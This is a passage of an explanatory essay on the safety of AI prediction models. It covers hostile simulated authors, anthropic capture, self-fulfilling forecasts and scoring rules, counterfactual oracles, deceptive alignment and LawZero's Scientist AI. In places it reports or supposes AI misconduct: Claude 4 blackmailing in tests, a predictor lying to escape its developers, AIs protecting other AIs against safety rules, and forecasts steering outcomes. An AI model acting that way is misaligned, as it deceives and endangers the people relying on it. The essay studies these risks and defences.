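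Timing seems to matter, but it isn't clear how. In the same experiments, adding good examples only in the last 1% of base-model training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, with 15.2% misaligned choices compared with 13.2%. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the training documents. Reflections included from the start of training reduced risky choices on moral dilemmas the training hadn't covered, but reflections added only at the end did not. The advantage of starting early grew from about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 19 points in a 3-billion-parameter model with five times as much training text. However, late reflections worked at least as well as early ones at helping the model resist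 attempts to trick it into harmful answers. The two teams used different kinds of text and different tests, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

Other work supports the view that early training has lasting effects. According to *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), models form internal representations of traits such as "evil" early in pretraining, and researchers can still use these to steer the finished assistant. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), assistants also picked up traits from stories about human characters, including arbitrary habits such as mentioning bees or crows after an unrelated cue. Removing every story about a villainous robot from the training data would therefore leave stories about human villains, which could also shape the assistant.

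All these experiments used small models or measured traits much simpler than a long-term plan to manipulate readers. The best-known case in a large model is Claude 4, which resorted to blackmail in some of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic considered whether training after pretraining had encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in safety training that let the model revert to what it had learned in pretraining. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company's belief that the original source was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The Next Web (2026) takes this to mean that the model was continuing a familiar kind of story.

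If so, the blackmail is a mild version of the hostile-author problem, in which the model predicted a villainous AI. But this explanation is still a hypothesis. In October 2026, Silicon Canals corrected an article that had presented it as proven, and noted that later models may have behaved better partly because their training data described the test. Tice and colleagues show that text about AI can have this kind of effect, but not that it caused the blackmail.

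A model may also predict different behavior for today's AI than for the far more capable AI that a very ambitious request would imply. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) points out that most real examples of chatbots in training text are well behaved, while discussions of superintelligence concentrate on things going wrong. The same paper warns that a model could interpret the assistant's role as a sincere AI or as a hostile one that is biding its time. If both would give the same answers during training, further training can't distinguish between them. Invented stories about good AI might make the sincere interpretation more likely, but they will also make the model's forecasts about AI too optimistic unless real AI systems behave as well as the ones in the stories.

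### Outputs that a machine can check

Most of these remedies are meant to control who the predicted author is. A user could instead accept only outputs that a computer can verify, such as a mathematical proof written in a formal language. If the proof is correct, it doesn't matter much who wrote it. The user could then ask for theorems that no person is likely to prove.

In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues thought this unlikely to help, because people knew how to verify almost none of the outputs they would want from a powerful AI. That is less true now, because in 2026 AI systems produced machine-checked proofs of mathematical theorems and software properties at scale. Users can therefore request more of what they want in a form that a machine can check.

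But a proof only guarantees the property that somebody wrote down. Suppose the user asks for a program with a proof that it can't crash with a memory error. A hostile author could meet that requirement with a program that sends private data to a stranger. People therefore have to choose the property themselves and make sure it covers what they care about. Nobody knows how to write "this plan will keep a superintelligence under control" in a form a computer could check.

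The other objection from 2023 was that the checking system may have flaws, and that an output becomes more dangerous once a person reads it. The user can reduce this risk by keeping the proof hidden and letting the checker report only whether it is valid. This can be enough for a theorem, since people can rely on the result without reading the proof. It is not enough when people need to read the explanation or run the program. Machine checking is therefore a good way to get mathematics and some software from an author the user doesn't trust, but it does little for the alignment research that the proposal was originally about.

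### Predictors that treat their data as a simulation

A hostile AI might influence a predictor without appearing in the predicted world. Suppose a future AI runs many simulations of the predictor and feeds each one data that look exactly like its real training data. A predictor that assigns some probability to this scenario can't determine from its data whether it is in a simulation, so it may also assign some probability to the simulator suddenly changing its future observations. By choosing those changes, the AI could affect what the real predictor predicts today. Hubinger and colleagues call this anthropic capture.

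This possibility sets a second minimum on the risk. If the model assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hostile simulation that can match any condition, and people would produce the requested work one time in 100, the chance that the predicted work comes from the simulation is about 9%. Adding conditions that make AI unlikely, such as a ruined chip factory, doesn't reduce this chance, because the simulation can include evidence of them just as easily. Asking about the past doesn't help either. The user can only avoid very unlikely conditions, which limits the predictor's usefulness.

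It is uncertain whether a real model would reason this way, and the answer depends on what the model takes its camera to be. A model might learn to predict one physical process, in which particular crawlers collect text from the actual internet. It would then ignore a simulated crawler, which would be a different camera. Alternatively, the model might consider every process that could have produced its data, including simulations, as an idealised method called Solomonoff induction does. Training can't easily separate these two kinds of model, because a simulation that copies the real data perfectly leads to the same predictions throughout training.

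One argument for the physical camera is that modeling simulations doesn't help a network predict its training text, so training shouldn't lead it to devote capacity to them. Hubinger and colleagues find this hopeful but not conclusive, because a model that learns a very general search for explanations would include simulations as a side effect. The recent experiments fit a simpler kind of model. An assistant that starts mentioning bees because a character in a story did doesn't seem to be weighing hypotheses about where its data came from. But these experiments used current models, and the worry is about predictors that reason much better about the world.

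A model could also consider the simulation but refuse to be influenced by it, as a person might refuse to give in to blackmail. Hubinger and colleagues think this would be hard to get from a pure predictor, because refusing on principle is something an agent does. They expect developers would have to look inside the model to be confident that it treats its camera as a physical object.

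## What happens when a prediction changes the outcome?

The mildest use of a predictor is to publish its forecasts and let people weigh them against everything else they know when deciding what to do. But people react to forecasts, so publishing one can change the outcome it describes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lender that predicts a borrower will probably default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

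People may react even to a forecaster with no ability. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered volunteers two boxes. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the volunteer would take only B, and nothing otherwise. The contents were fixed before the volunteer chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more. Yet 41 of 100 people took only B, compared with 26 of 100 when a random wheel had decided the contents.

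In a later experiment, the supposed AI contained no prediction algorithm and gave each person the same prediction five times in a row. Its overall accuracy still rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because people changed their choices. Some of this change may be ordinary learning, since people who kept finding box B empty had a good reason to start taking both boxes.

### Two correct forecasts for one bank

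Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's probability that a bank will have a run, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. If the published probability is below 0.3, most depositors stay calm, and the real probability of a run is 0.10. If it is 0.3 or more, they panic, and the real probability is 0.99.

Announcements of 0.10 and 0.99 are both fixed points, meaning predictions that are still correct after people have reacted to them, so accuracy doesn't determine which of the two to announce. The announcement of 0.99 is also self-fulfilling, because it causes the run.

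A predictor that picked whichever announcement had the highest expected score would pick 0.99. Under the log score, which is a language model's usual training loss with the sign reversed, the expected scores are:

- for announcing 0.10: 0.10 × ln 0.10 + 0.90 × ln 0.90 ≈ −0.33
- for announcing 0.99: 0.99 × ln 0.99 + 0.01 × ln 0.01 ≈ −0.06

Forecasting a run scores better because the outcome is then nearly certain. A correct forecast of 0.01 would have the same expected score as a correct forecast of 0.99, so if calm depositors had only a one in 1,000 chance of starting a run, the same predictor would give the forecast that keeps them calm. The score depends on how predictable the outcome is, and predictable outcomes aren't generally good. As an extreme example, Hubinger and colleagues point out that dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

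Hubinger and colleagues argue that if people refused to go along with forecasts of disaster, the predictor would do best with futures that are predictable and look good to its readers, who are poor judges of complicated, distant futures. People can also bring about a result that none of them wants. If shareholders trust a forecast that the share price will fall, each is better off selling, although all of them would prefer the price to rise.

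### When the highest-scoring forecast is wrong

In the bank example, the highest-scoring announcement is correct, but in other cases it often is not. Perdomo and colleagues call predictions that influence their outcomes performative, and they distinguish two properties a developer might want in a model. A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible loss, counting its own influence on the outcomes. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the outcomes it causes, so retraining on those outcomes would leave it unchanged.

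One of their examples, with simpler numbers, shows the difference. Suppose that when the forecast for heads is p, a coin's real chance of heads is q = 0.525 + 0.25p. The only fixed point is 0.70. If the forecaster's penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result (the Brier score), the expected penalty is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is the forecaster's error and the second is the coin's unpredictability. Announcing 0.70 gives a penalty of 0.210. Announcing 0.80 raises the real chance only to 0.725, so the forecast is 7.5 percentage points too high. The penalty still falls to 0.205, because making the coin more lopsided lowers the second term by more than the error raises the first.

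The Brier and log scores are both strictly proper, so only the honest forecast has the highest expected score when forecasts don't affect outcomes. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) studied what remains of this guarantee when forecasts do affect outcomes. They proved that if the influence varies smoothly and somewhat randomly, the highest-scoring forecast almost never matches the probabilities that result from announcing it, unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In simulations with five possible outcomes, the average distance between the announced and resulting probabilities was 0.10 (the square root of the summed squared differences). The simulated influences were arbitrary, so this figure isn't an estimate of the errors in real use.

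For yes/no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as desired if we know a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome. But such a rule penalizes errors very unevenly. Suppose each one-point change in the forecast can move the real probability by up to one percentage point, and we want errors below one point. The rule that Oesterheld and colleagues constructed would then penalize a small error near a probability of two thirds over 4,000 times as heavily as the same error near one half. They proved that every rule with this guarantee has the same kind of unevenness, and that no proper scoring rule can give the guarantee when there are three or more outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) presents a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model of yes/no prediction that includes audits.

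Developers could also retrain the predictor on whatever followed its last forecast, instead of choosing forecasts by their expected score. If the newspaper first announced a run probability of 0.05 for many similar banks, it would see runs at 10% of them, move to 0.10 and stay there. If it started at 0.40, it would see runs at 99% and move to 0.99. Retraining thus reaches a fixed point without favoring the more predictable one, but the first forecast determines which one it reaches, and so whether most of the banks survive.

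Retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it does if the loss function is well behaved and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes the second condition. It proves that learning methods that eventually do almost as well as the best single model in hindsight produce a stable mixture of models.

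Some questions have no correct forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many infections exceeds 50%, a high forecast keeps infections low and a low forecast lets them surge, so every announced forecast is wrong. This can happen only because the officials' response jumps at 50%. If it varied continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast would still be correct after it was announced (a fixed point).

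### Forecasts of the form "if we do A, then B"

The officials could instead ask for two forecasts, one of infections with social distancing and one without. A correct answer exists for each, because the forecasts influence infections only through the officials' choice. Boeken and colleagues proved that correct answers are guaranteed only if the condition each forecast assumes covers every route by which the forecast can affect the outcome. Forecasts of a bank run with and without an emergency loan would lack this guarantee if depositors could read them, because the forecasts could then influence whether depositors withdraw their money.

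A condition can also be too vague. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes a professor who asks how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant, without specifying the meal. If the forecast is that they won't enjoy it, they may order something cheap and make the forecast come true.

Even under good conditions, nobody sees what the rejected action would have led to, so nobody can score the forecast for it. Suppose drug A cures 50% of patients, drug B cures 25%, and a hospital uses whichever has the better forecast. If the predictor forecasts both rates accurately, the hospital chooses drug A and the predictor's expected Brier penalty is 0.25. If it instead forecasts 20% for drug A and 25% for drug B, the hospital chooses drug B and the expected penalty falls to 0.19. The hospital then uses the worse drug, sees that the forecast for it was accurate, and never discovers that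 the forecast for drug A was false.

This example is based on one that Othman and Sandholm published in 2010. They proved that when a decision-maker relies on one predictor and always takes the action with the best forecast, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent such lies.

Occasional random choice can restore the incentive to be honest. Suppose the hospital gives each patient the better-looking drug with probability 0.98 and the other one with probability 0.02. It then divides each penalty by the probability of the choice that led to it, so results from the rarely used drug count 50 times. In the expected total, the probabilities cancel:

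0.98 × (penalty for one drug / 0.98) + 0.02 × (penalty for the other / 0.02).

The total is the sum of the two penalties, whichever drug the hospital prefers. The predictor can't improve it by changing the hospital's choice, and does best by being honest about both drugs.

| How the hospital chooses and scores | Penalty if honest | Penalty if lying about drug A |
|---|---|---|
| Always uses the better-looking drug | 0.250 | 0.188 |
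| 2% random choice, ordinary scores | 0.249 | 0.191 |
| 2% random choice, weighted scores | 0.438 | 0.528 |

In the table, random choice doesn't help much without the weights. Hudson, who credits the method to Chen and colleagues (2011), points out its drawbacks. The decision-maker must sometimes take the inferior action. In this example that lowers the cure rate from 50% to 49.5%, which a hospital might accept, but nobody should risk a catastrophe at random to keep a predictor honest. The weights also require the exact probabilities of people's own choices, which they may not know. If the hospital chose an action only once in a million decisions, it would need about a million decisions to observe the result once.

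The hospital could instead reward the predictor for each cure, so that it would lose reward by lying about drug A. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a bonus for accuracy is safe if the bonus is smaller than the difference in value between the actions. But rewarding good outcomes requires the decision-maker to write down what counts as one. Hubinger and colleagues remark that anyone who could do so would essentially be building an agent. If the hospital measured cures with sensors, such an agent would also have a reason to tamper with the sensors.

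Boeken and colleagues also propose penalizing only the predictor's error, (p − q)², and leaving out the outcome's unpredictability, q(1 − q). The predictor then isn't rewarded for steering people towards predictable outcomes. In the hospital example, it no longer gains from a false forecast about drug A, but it isn't yet penalized for one either. The decision-maker has to estimate the error from repeated cases, at least two for each action taken, so the method can't score a forecast about a single war or election.

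### Predictors in competition

Hudson's own solution is to use two or more predictors and score each one by how much better it does than the others. If the outcome becomes easier to predict, all their scores improve equally, so the differences stay the same.

Suppose two predictors both forecast that drug A cures 20% of patients. They tie, so each scores zero. If one switches to the honest forecast of 50%, and the hospital acts on the more favorable forecast for each drug, the hospital will choose drug A. The honest predictor's expected penalty is then 0.25 and its rival's is 0.34, so the honest predictor wins by 0.09. Exaggerating the benefits of drug B also fails, because the hospital would then use drug B and an honest rival would win.

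Hudson proved that under this arrangement, the decision-maker takes the best action in every equilibrium (where no predictor can gain by changing only its own forecast), and every predictor is honest about that action. He also proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones like this guarantee that result, so developers probably won't get it by accident. Forecasts for rejected actions can still be somewhat wrong. Choosing actions at random can correct these too, and with competing predictors, the random choice can be limited to actions the decision-maker finds acceptable.

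The proofs assume that every predictor has access to the true probabilities. Real predictors have different information from one another, and Hudson has tested the scheme with such predictors only in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where it still worked.

The scheme also depends on conditional forecasts. Suppose two competing predictors both announce a 0.10 probability of a bank run, and depositors react to the higher forecast. A predictor that switches to 0.99 will cause a run and beat its rival by about 2.2 points of log score. Competition would then make a run more likely.

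### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed a different approach, the counterfactual oracle. An oracle is an AI that only answers questions, and theirs can earn a reward only when no one reads its answer. They assumed the worst case, an extremely intelligent system that would manipulate people through its answers if it gained anything by doing so.

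After the oracle answers, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits for the event, compares it to the hidden answer and gives the oracle its score. The rest of the time, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer. If I is 1 when the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where F is the true value, o is the oracle's answer and S is a proper scoring rule. The oracle doesn't know in advance whether anyone will read its answer, but the answer matters to its reward only if nobody does. It therefore does best by predicting what will happen if nobody reads it.

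This works very well for the bank. If depositors stay calm when there is no announcement, the oracle answers 0.10, and that answer is still correct after the newspaper prints it. In general, though, the answer describes what would happen if no forecast were published. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. One company would earn 6 with no published forecast. Publishing a forecast of 6 raised its profit to 7.8, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true once published. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones.

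A prediction that turns out wrong because people acted on it can be useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that we want this from warnings about future dangers. It also describes a variant in which answers are hidden from people only in the model that the oracle plans with, so people still receive every answer.

In the original design, the oracle learns only from hidden answers, so if one answer in 100 is hidden, it learns nothing from the other 99. A machine must also be able to score each answer without help. To ask whether a treatment works, people must be willing to test it even when they can't see the oracle's answer.

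Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle could anticipate this, and would then predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. Hubinger and colleagues extend this into a more serious objection. Suppose the newspaper's predictor picks 0.99 and nobody reads it, but a rival newspaper's model is good enough to infer the answer. If the rival prints 0.99, depositors panic, and the hidden answer has caused a run. A predictor could have a similar influence if many models reason alike, because its choice of answer is then evidence about what the others will announce.

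Hubinger and colleagues conclude that hiding one predictor's answers isn't enough, and that the predicted world should probably contain no powerful AI. As with hostile authors, the user would have to describe such a world without making the conditions too unlikely. People rarely ignore a powerful forecasting system, so if the user tries to hide an answer by simply stating that people ignored it, the predictor may infer that a hostile AI is in control. It helps if people commit in advance to ignoring the answer whenever a random draw gives a certain number, but the predictor might still infer that somebody rigged the draw.

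Users could also ask only about the past, which a forecast can't affect, but they would lose most of the value of forecasting.

Another proposal by Armstrong and O'Rourke limits the oracle to a short list of answers that people already consider safe. This makes it hard for the oracle to send a manipulative message, but the list could still include "yes", and answering "yes" to "Will there be a run on this bank?" could cause the run.

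Ideally, a predictor would forecast the effects of its own announcements but never choose an announcement for its effects. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) aims to produce such a predictor through training that never rewards downstream effects. Even this predictor might have to announce one of the bank's two correct probabilities, and accuracy alone wouldn't determine which.

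### Have trained models steered outcomes?

A predictor won't necessarily use its influence just because doing so would raise its score. Ordinary training adjusts a model to fit outcomes that have already happened, without accounting for how a different forecast would have changed them. When the data are historical, the model's forecasts can't have affected them. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that such data also contain no cases in which a forecast could have influenced the outcome and the model was right to ignore that influence. How the model will behave once people read its forecasts therefore depends on how it generalizes.

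Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested several training methods on very simple problems. In one, a model predicted two random numbers that each averaged zero, so the best forecast for each was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them made the other easier to predict in the next round. Models trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never exploited this.

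The result changed when the researchers added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that had made its own future easier now looked better than the others, so it was copied. This happened often in large populations. In three of five runs of a related test, Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, also sacrificed immediate reward for later reward, even though the researchers had set it to value only immediate reward and had not used population-based training.

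Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site whose recommender predicted what readers would click on. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but also changed the readers' interests faster and further. The researchers tried to prevent this by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not on the news site. The experiment shows that models trained on the same measure of accuracy can behave differently depending on how developers select them. It doesn't measure how easily a recommender could change real people, because the simulated readers were programmed to be suggestible.

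Hudson notes that commercial competition could select in a similar way if customers keep the forecasting services with the best records. Hudson's simulation gives further evidence that a model can learn to manipulate, although its training deliberately included the effect of each forecast on the decision. The model became more accurate about the actions people took and less accurate about those they didn't take, and people's outcomes stopped improving earlier than with competing predictors.

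None of these experiments shows a large language model steering real events towards its forecasts, and much of the training for such models gives them no opportunity to do so. For example, *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) describes models rewarded with five proper scoring rules on questions about news events that were already over. The models learned to forecast differently under different rules, but they couldn't affect the answers.

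*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang et al., 2026) presents an environment that trains agents to forecast real events that have not happened yet and rewards them according to what happens. If people acted on an agent's forecasts before the events took place, the reward could reinforce self-fulfilling forecasts. Developers can largely prevent this by withholding training forecasts from anyone who might act on them until the outcome is known.

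## Does training only for prediction keep goals out of the model?

Withholding forecasts from people during training removes the reward for influencing events, but the model could still have goals. Training measures only how well a model predicts, and a model can predict well to serve another goal. Suppose a model's goal is to copy itself onto other computers. During training, accurate forecasts serve that goal, because the developers would change or discard a model that predicted badly. Once people rely on the model, it can give a few false forecasts when they would help it escape. Its training loss would look just like an honest predictor's. Researchers call this possibility deceptive alignment, and it would undermine every use of a predictor described so far.

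### Is prediction an easy target?

Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2023 that if training favors simple solutions, it should find a predictor more easily than a well-meaning agent. Any capable model has to represent the process that produces its data, so training only has to get it to report what that process will produce next. A well-meaning agent also needs an accurate idea of what people want, the ability to apply it in unfamiliar situations, and the motivation to act on it.

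This argument is less reassuring about bad goals, because many of them are simple too. "Make as many copies of yourself as possible" is much shorter than a description of human values. A pure predictor might still be simpler than an agent with that goal, because the agent also has to plan.

The counter-argument is that a strong predictor also has to plan. To predict the next page of a difficult proof with limited computation, a model has to choose which approach to try, when to give up on it, and which intermediate results to keep. Making these choices is planning, even though the actions are only steps of reasoning. A network that already contains a planner would become an agent with other goals if the planner were given a different target.

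However, planning one's own reasoning is much narrower than planning actions in the world. A chess program plans extremely well but has no goals outside the game. There is more reason to worry about a predictor, because it also has a detailed model of the world, including its developers. Neither argument establishes what training will produce.

### Facts and claims

LawZero, a non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in 2025, is designing a predictor called the Scientist AI to avoid this problem. Bengio and colleagues argue that today's language models can acquire unintended goals in two ways. In pretraining they learn to imitate people, who have drives such as self-preservation. Developers then reward them for answers that human raters like, which teaches them to have certain effects on people. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that imitation could explain some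 behavior that serves no assigned task, such as AIs breaking safety rules to protect other AIs. This is also plausible given the earlier experiments, in which stories about AI changed how small models behaved.

LawZero proposes to counter imitation by rewriting the training data. An ordinary language model is trained on text as it stands, so it learns to predict true and false sentences alike. The Scientist AI's data would contain only true statements, of two kinds. Direct measurements, outputs of programs that somebody has run, and proven theorems become factual statements. Everything else becomes a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a certain time and place. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward becomes a record that the society's website stated this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. Text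 that is neither true nor false, such as "Hello!", is handled the same way, since it is true that somebody said it.

Suppose 80% of web pages on some subject repeat a myth that direct measurements contradict. A language model asked to continue a sentence on the subject may well repeat the myth, since most such sentences continue that way. The Scientist AI should give a probability of about 80% that the next page will repeat the myth, and close to 0% that the myth is true. Someone who wants the truth would ask it whether the claim is true, rather than what the next page will say.

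If this works, users could condition the Scientist AI on facts as well as on observations. A hostile author would also have much less opportunity to influence the user, who would read a probability instead of a document.

### How the model infers facts it never observes

Most interesting facts never appear in such data as factual statements. For example, a historian's claim about a medieval king appears only as a record that the historian made it. The model therefore represents the truth of the claim as a latent variable (a variable that is not directly observed). For each recorded claim, training requires the model to account for the claim's truth as part of the explanation for why somebody made it.

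Suppose a thousand sources in several languages state that a compound is poisonous. The fact that it is poisonous would explain all of them, along with hospital admissions and animal test results. Without that fact, the model would need a separate explanation for each. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect training to favor explanations that refer to facts, but they treat this as an assumption to test experimentally. Many sources can also agree because they copied one another, so the dates and names attached to the records matter.

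The ideal answer to a question is a Bayesian posterior,

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n).

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, D_n is the set of n training records, and P_0 is a prior over causal explanations of the world that favors short ones. Nobody can compute this exactly, so developers train a network, the predictor Q, to approximate it. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* uses the example of whether it will rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030. The predictor might output a probability of 0.05.

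For harder questions, a second trained model called the explainer proposes other statements that may be relevant. It doesn't decide whether they are true. The predictor assigns them probabilities, and the system averages over the possibilities. Suppose the question is whether a bridge will close this year, and the explainer proposes "the bridge has a fatigue crack". The predictor gives the crack a probability of 0.2. It gives closure a probability of 0.9 with a crack and 0.05 without one. The answer is then

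0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22.

A real question could involve a huge number of statements, so the system would sample a few sets of them and average the results. People could inspect the statements behind an answer. During training, the same process corrects the predictor's probabilities for facts it never observes, because those probabilities affect how well it explains the records. Training would also penalize an explanation that sounded good but did not support its conclusion, because such an explanation would make the probabilities inconsistent.

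### Consequence-invariant training

The second part of the design requires training to be consequence-invariant, which means that no update or selection may depend on what the model's outputs cause once it is deployed. Bengio and colleagues apply this rule to the loss, the way training updates the network, and the choice of which saved version to release.

Developers therefore can't base the model's reward on whether users liked its answers or on predicted consequences. They also can't release ten versions and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often, because that could favor self-fulfilling forecasts.

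The model can still learn to answer questions about consequences, including the effects of publishing its own forecasts. If a published forecast causes a bank run, developers may add the run to a later model's training data, like any other event.

LawZero illustrates the purpose of the rule with a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose at the World Cup and then throws the game. His prediction is accurate because he could influence the result. A model trained on a fixed set of past records cannot influence the outcomes it is trained to predict, because they have already happened.

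Bengio and colleagues also state the rule mathematically. Some ways of relabeling the possible futures, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss, leave the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Consequence-invariant training must treat a predictor and its relabeled version alike. Rewarding a predictor for making coins land heads would break this symmetry.

In one of Bengio and colleagues' examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, and the announced forecast affects which way it goes. A predictor with left-right symmetry can't steer the marker from everywhere on the line to a chosen point on the right, because it would also have to steer toward the matching point on the left. But it could steer toward the exact middle, which is its own mirror image. The protection is therefore strongest against harms that have many equally likely mirror images, and an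 AI escaping from its developers has no obvious mirror image. Bengio and colleagues don't analyze how many real harms have them. They also acknowledge that this symmetry is hard to check from a model's behavior, and that the exact relationship between the two versions of the rule needs more work.

### The safety bound

Training that never rewards steering could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. The paper's main theorem limits the chance of this.

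The designers choose a harmful event H, such as the system copying itself to an outside server. They run the predictor behind a guardrail, a check that withholds any answer the predictor rates as too likely to cause H. A predictor is dangerous if using it this way would increase the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, compared with releasing no answers. (The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a limit of 0.69 in log-odds lets the odds double.) A dangerous predictor's answers can pass the guardrail only if it underestimates their risk.

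Next, imagine sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the ideal posterior. The theorem uses two quantities:

- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's settings are random.
- C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction in any band.

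At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in every band at most one in a billion untrained predictors is dangerous, and that training makes dangerous ones at most 1,000 times as common within their band. The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is then at most 1,000 × 1/1,000,000,000, or one in a million. If training could make them a billion times as common, the limit would be 1, which rules nothing out.

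The bands separate two effects of training. Training moves predictors toward lower loss, which is what developers want, but it might also favor dangerous predictors over equally accurate harmless ones.

Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because serious harm usually requires many errors that fit together. In one example, a chatbot gradually causes severe mental illness in 100 healthy users, and the predictor has to wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If each of these 10,000 errors had an independent 1% chance, the probability of them all occurring would be 10^−20,000.

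The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, and in this example they probably wouldn't be. A predictor that underrates risks to mental health might make all 10,000 errors. If one predictor in 1,000 in some band had this bias, R_shell would be at least one in 1,000, however many replies the harm required. According to the paper's appendix, dangerous predictors could also be much more common if harmful errors line up with the ways a network can change most freely without affecting its loss.

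The argument for a small C_bad is that training that never rewards consequences cannot directly favor dangerous predictors. It could favor them only if being dangerous happened to correlate with something training does respond to, such as accuracy.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is itself consequence-invariant | Proved |
| The bound holds, given C_bad and R_shell | Proved |
| Overconfident answers become rare if the predictor converges to the ideal posterior | Proved |
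| The predictor does converge on the questions people ask | Assumed |
| Explanations that refer to facts win out over explanations from claims alone | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| Factual statements keep their ordinary meaning | Assumed, with informal arguments |
| The prior and the data don't favor harmful outcomes | Assumed |
| R_shell and C_bad are small | Assumed, with informal arguments |
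| The ideal posterior is safe enough behind a guardrail | Assumed |

The proof of the bound only adds up the bands, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. The last assumption matters a great deal, because if even the ideal posterior were dangerous behind its guardrail, predictors very close to it would probably be dangerous too, and R_shell would be near 1.

The paper also gives a weaker result that doesn't assume that C_bad is small. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so it eventually becomes safe if the ideal posterior is safe. But developers always stop training before the predictor reaches the ideal, so this result doesn't cover the models they would actually have.

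LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. It also claims there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem doesn't establish that, because it doesn't show that dangerous predictors make up a smaller fraction of the more accurate bands.

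### What the argument leaves out

The argument covers only a predictor that itself works toward harm. Bengio and colleagues exclude misuse, such as a person using honest forecasts to plan an attack, and honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation. The theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior, not by the real world, so every part of the system could miss a hazard that left no trace in the training records.

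The argument also doesn't cover agents built on top of the predictor, which many developers will want to build, or interactions between several predictors. For instance, two banks could each use a safe predictor and still start a panic by reacting to each other's forecasts. The argument also leaves out attackers who craft misleading questions and people who plant records in the training data.

A model may also use information that can't be put into words. The explainer can propose only statements in language, so a belief that exists only in the network's internal activity would never appear in an explanation. Bengio and colleagues therefore say they have only partly solved the reporter problem. They argue that the bound doesn't require a full solution, because a hidden agent would still have to make many coordinated errors to do harm.

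The reporter problem could also affect the meaning of a factual statement. To the model, "the diamond is in the vault" might come to mean that a very well-informed person would conclude it is there. Bengio and colleagues reply that a shifted meaning would fit badly with measurements, translations and logical consequences of the statement. This is convincing where some record would expose the difference, but it doesn't help with tampering that nobody could ever detect, because every record would fit both meanings.

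### Would it predict less well?

Critics of an earlier version of the design objected that a model trained to ignore its own influence would wrongly predict a world in which nobody listens to it. The 2026 version mostly avoids this problem because it excludes the model's influence only from the training signal. The predictor treats a published forecast as an outside intervention and has to estimate, for example, how likely a bank run would be if the bank's customers read a forecast putting the probability at 0.99. If more than one forecast would be correct once published, ordinary program code chooses between them using rules that people have checked, such as preferring the less harmful one. The model would still need examples to learn how people react to forecasts, and Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial cases and adding the results to the training data.

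Another objection is that science requires action. Without experiments or prior assumptions, nobody can tell whether one thing causes another or both have a common cause. However, the training data would contain the results of many past experiments, and the model could include the assumption that causes come before effects. People or separate code could also run new experiments. If a trained component chooses which databases to search or which simulations to run, its developers may reward it only for improving the predictor's answers.

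That seems reasonable for databases and simulations. Choosing experiments in the physical world is riskier, because a system can also improve its forecasts by making the world easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues leave the design of such a system to later work. They warn that training the predictor itself through interaction and feedback would bring back the pressure their design removes.

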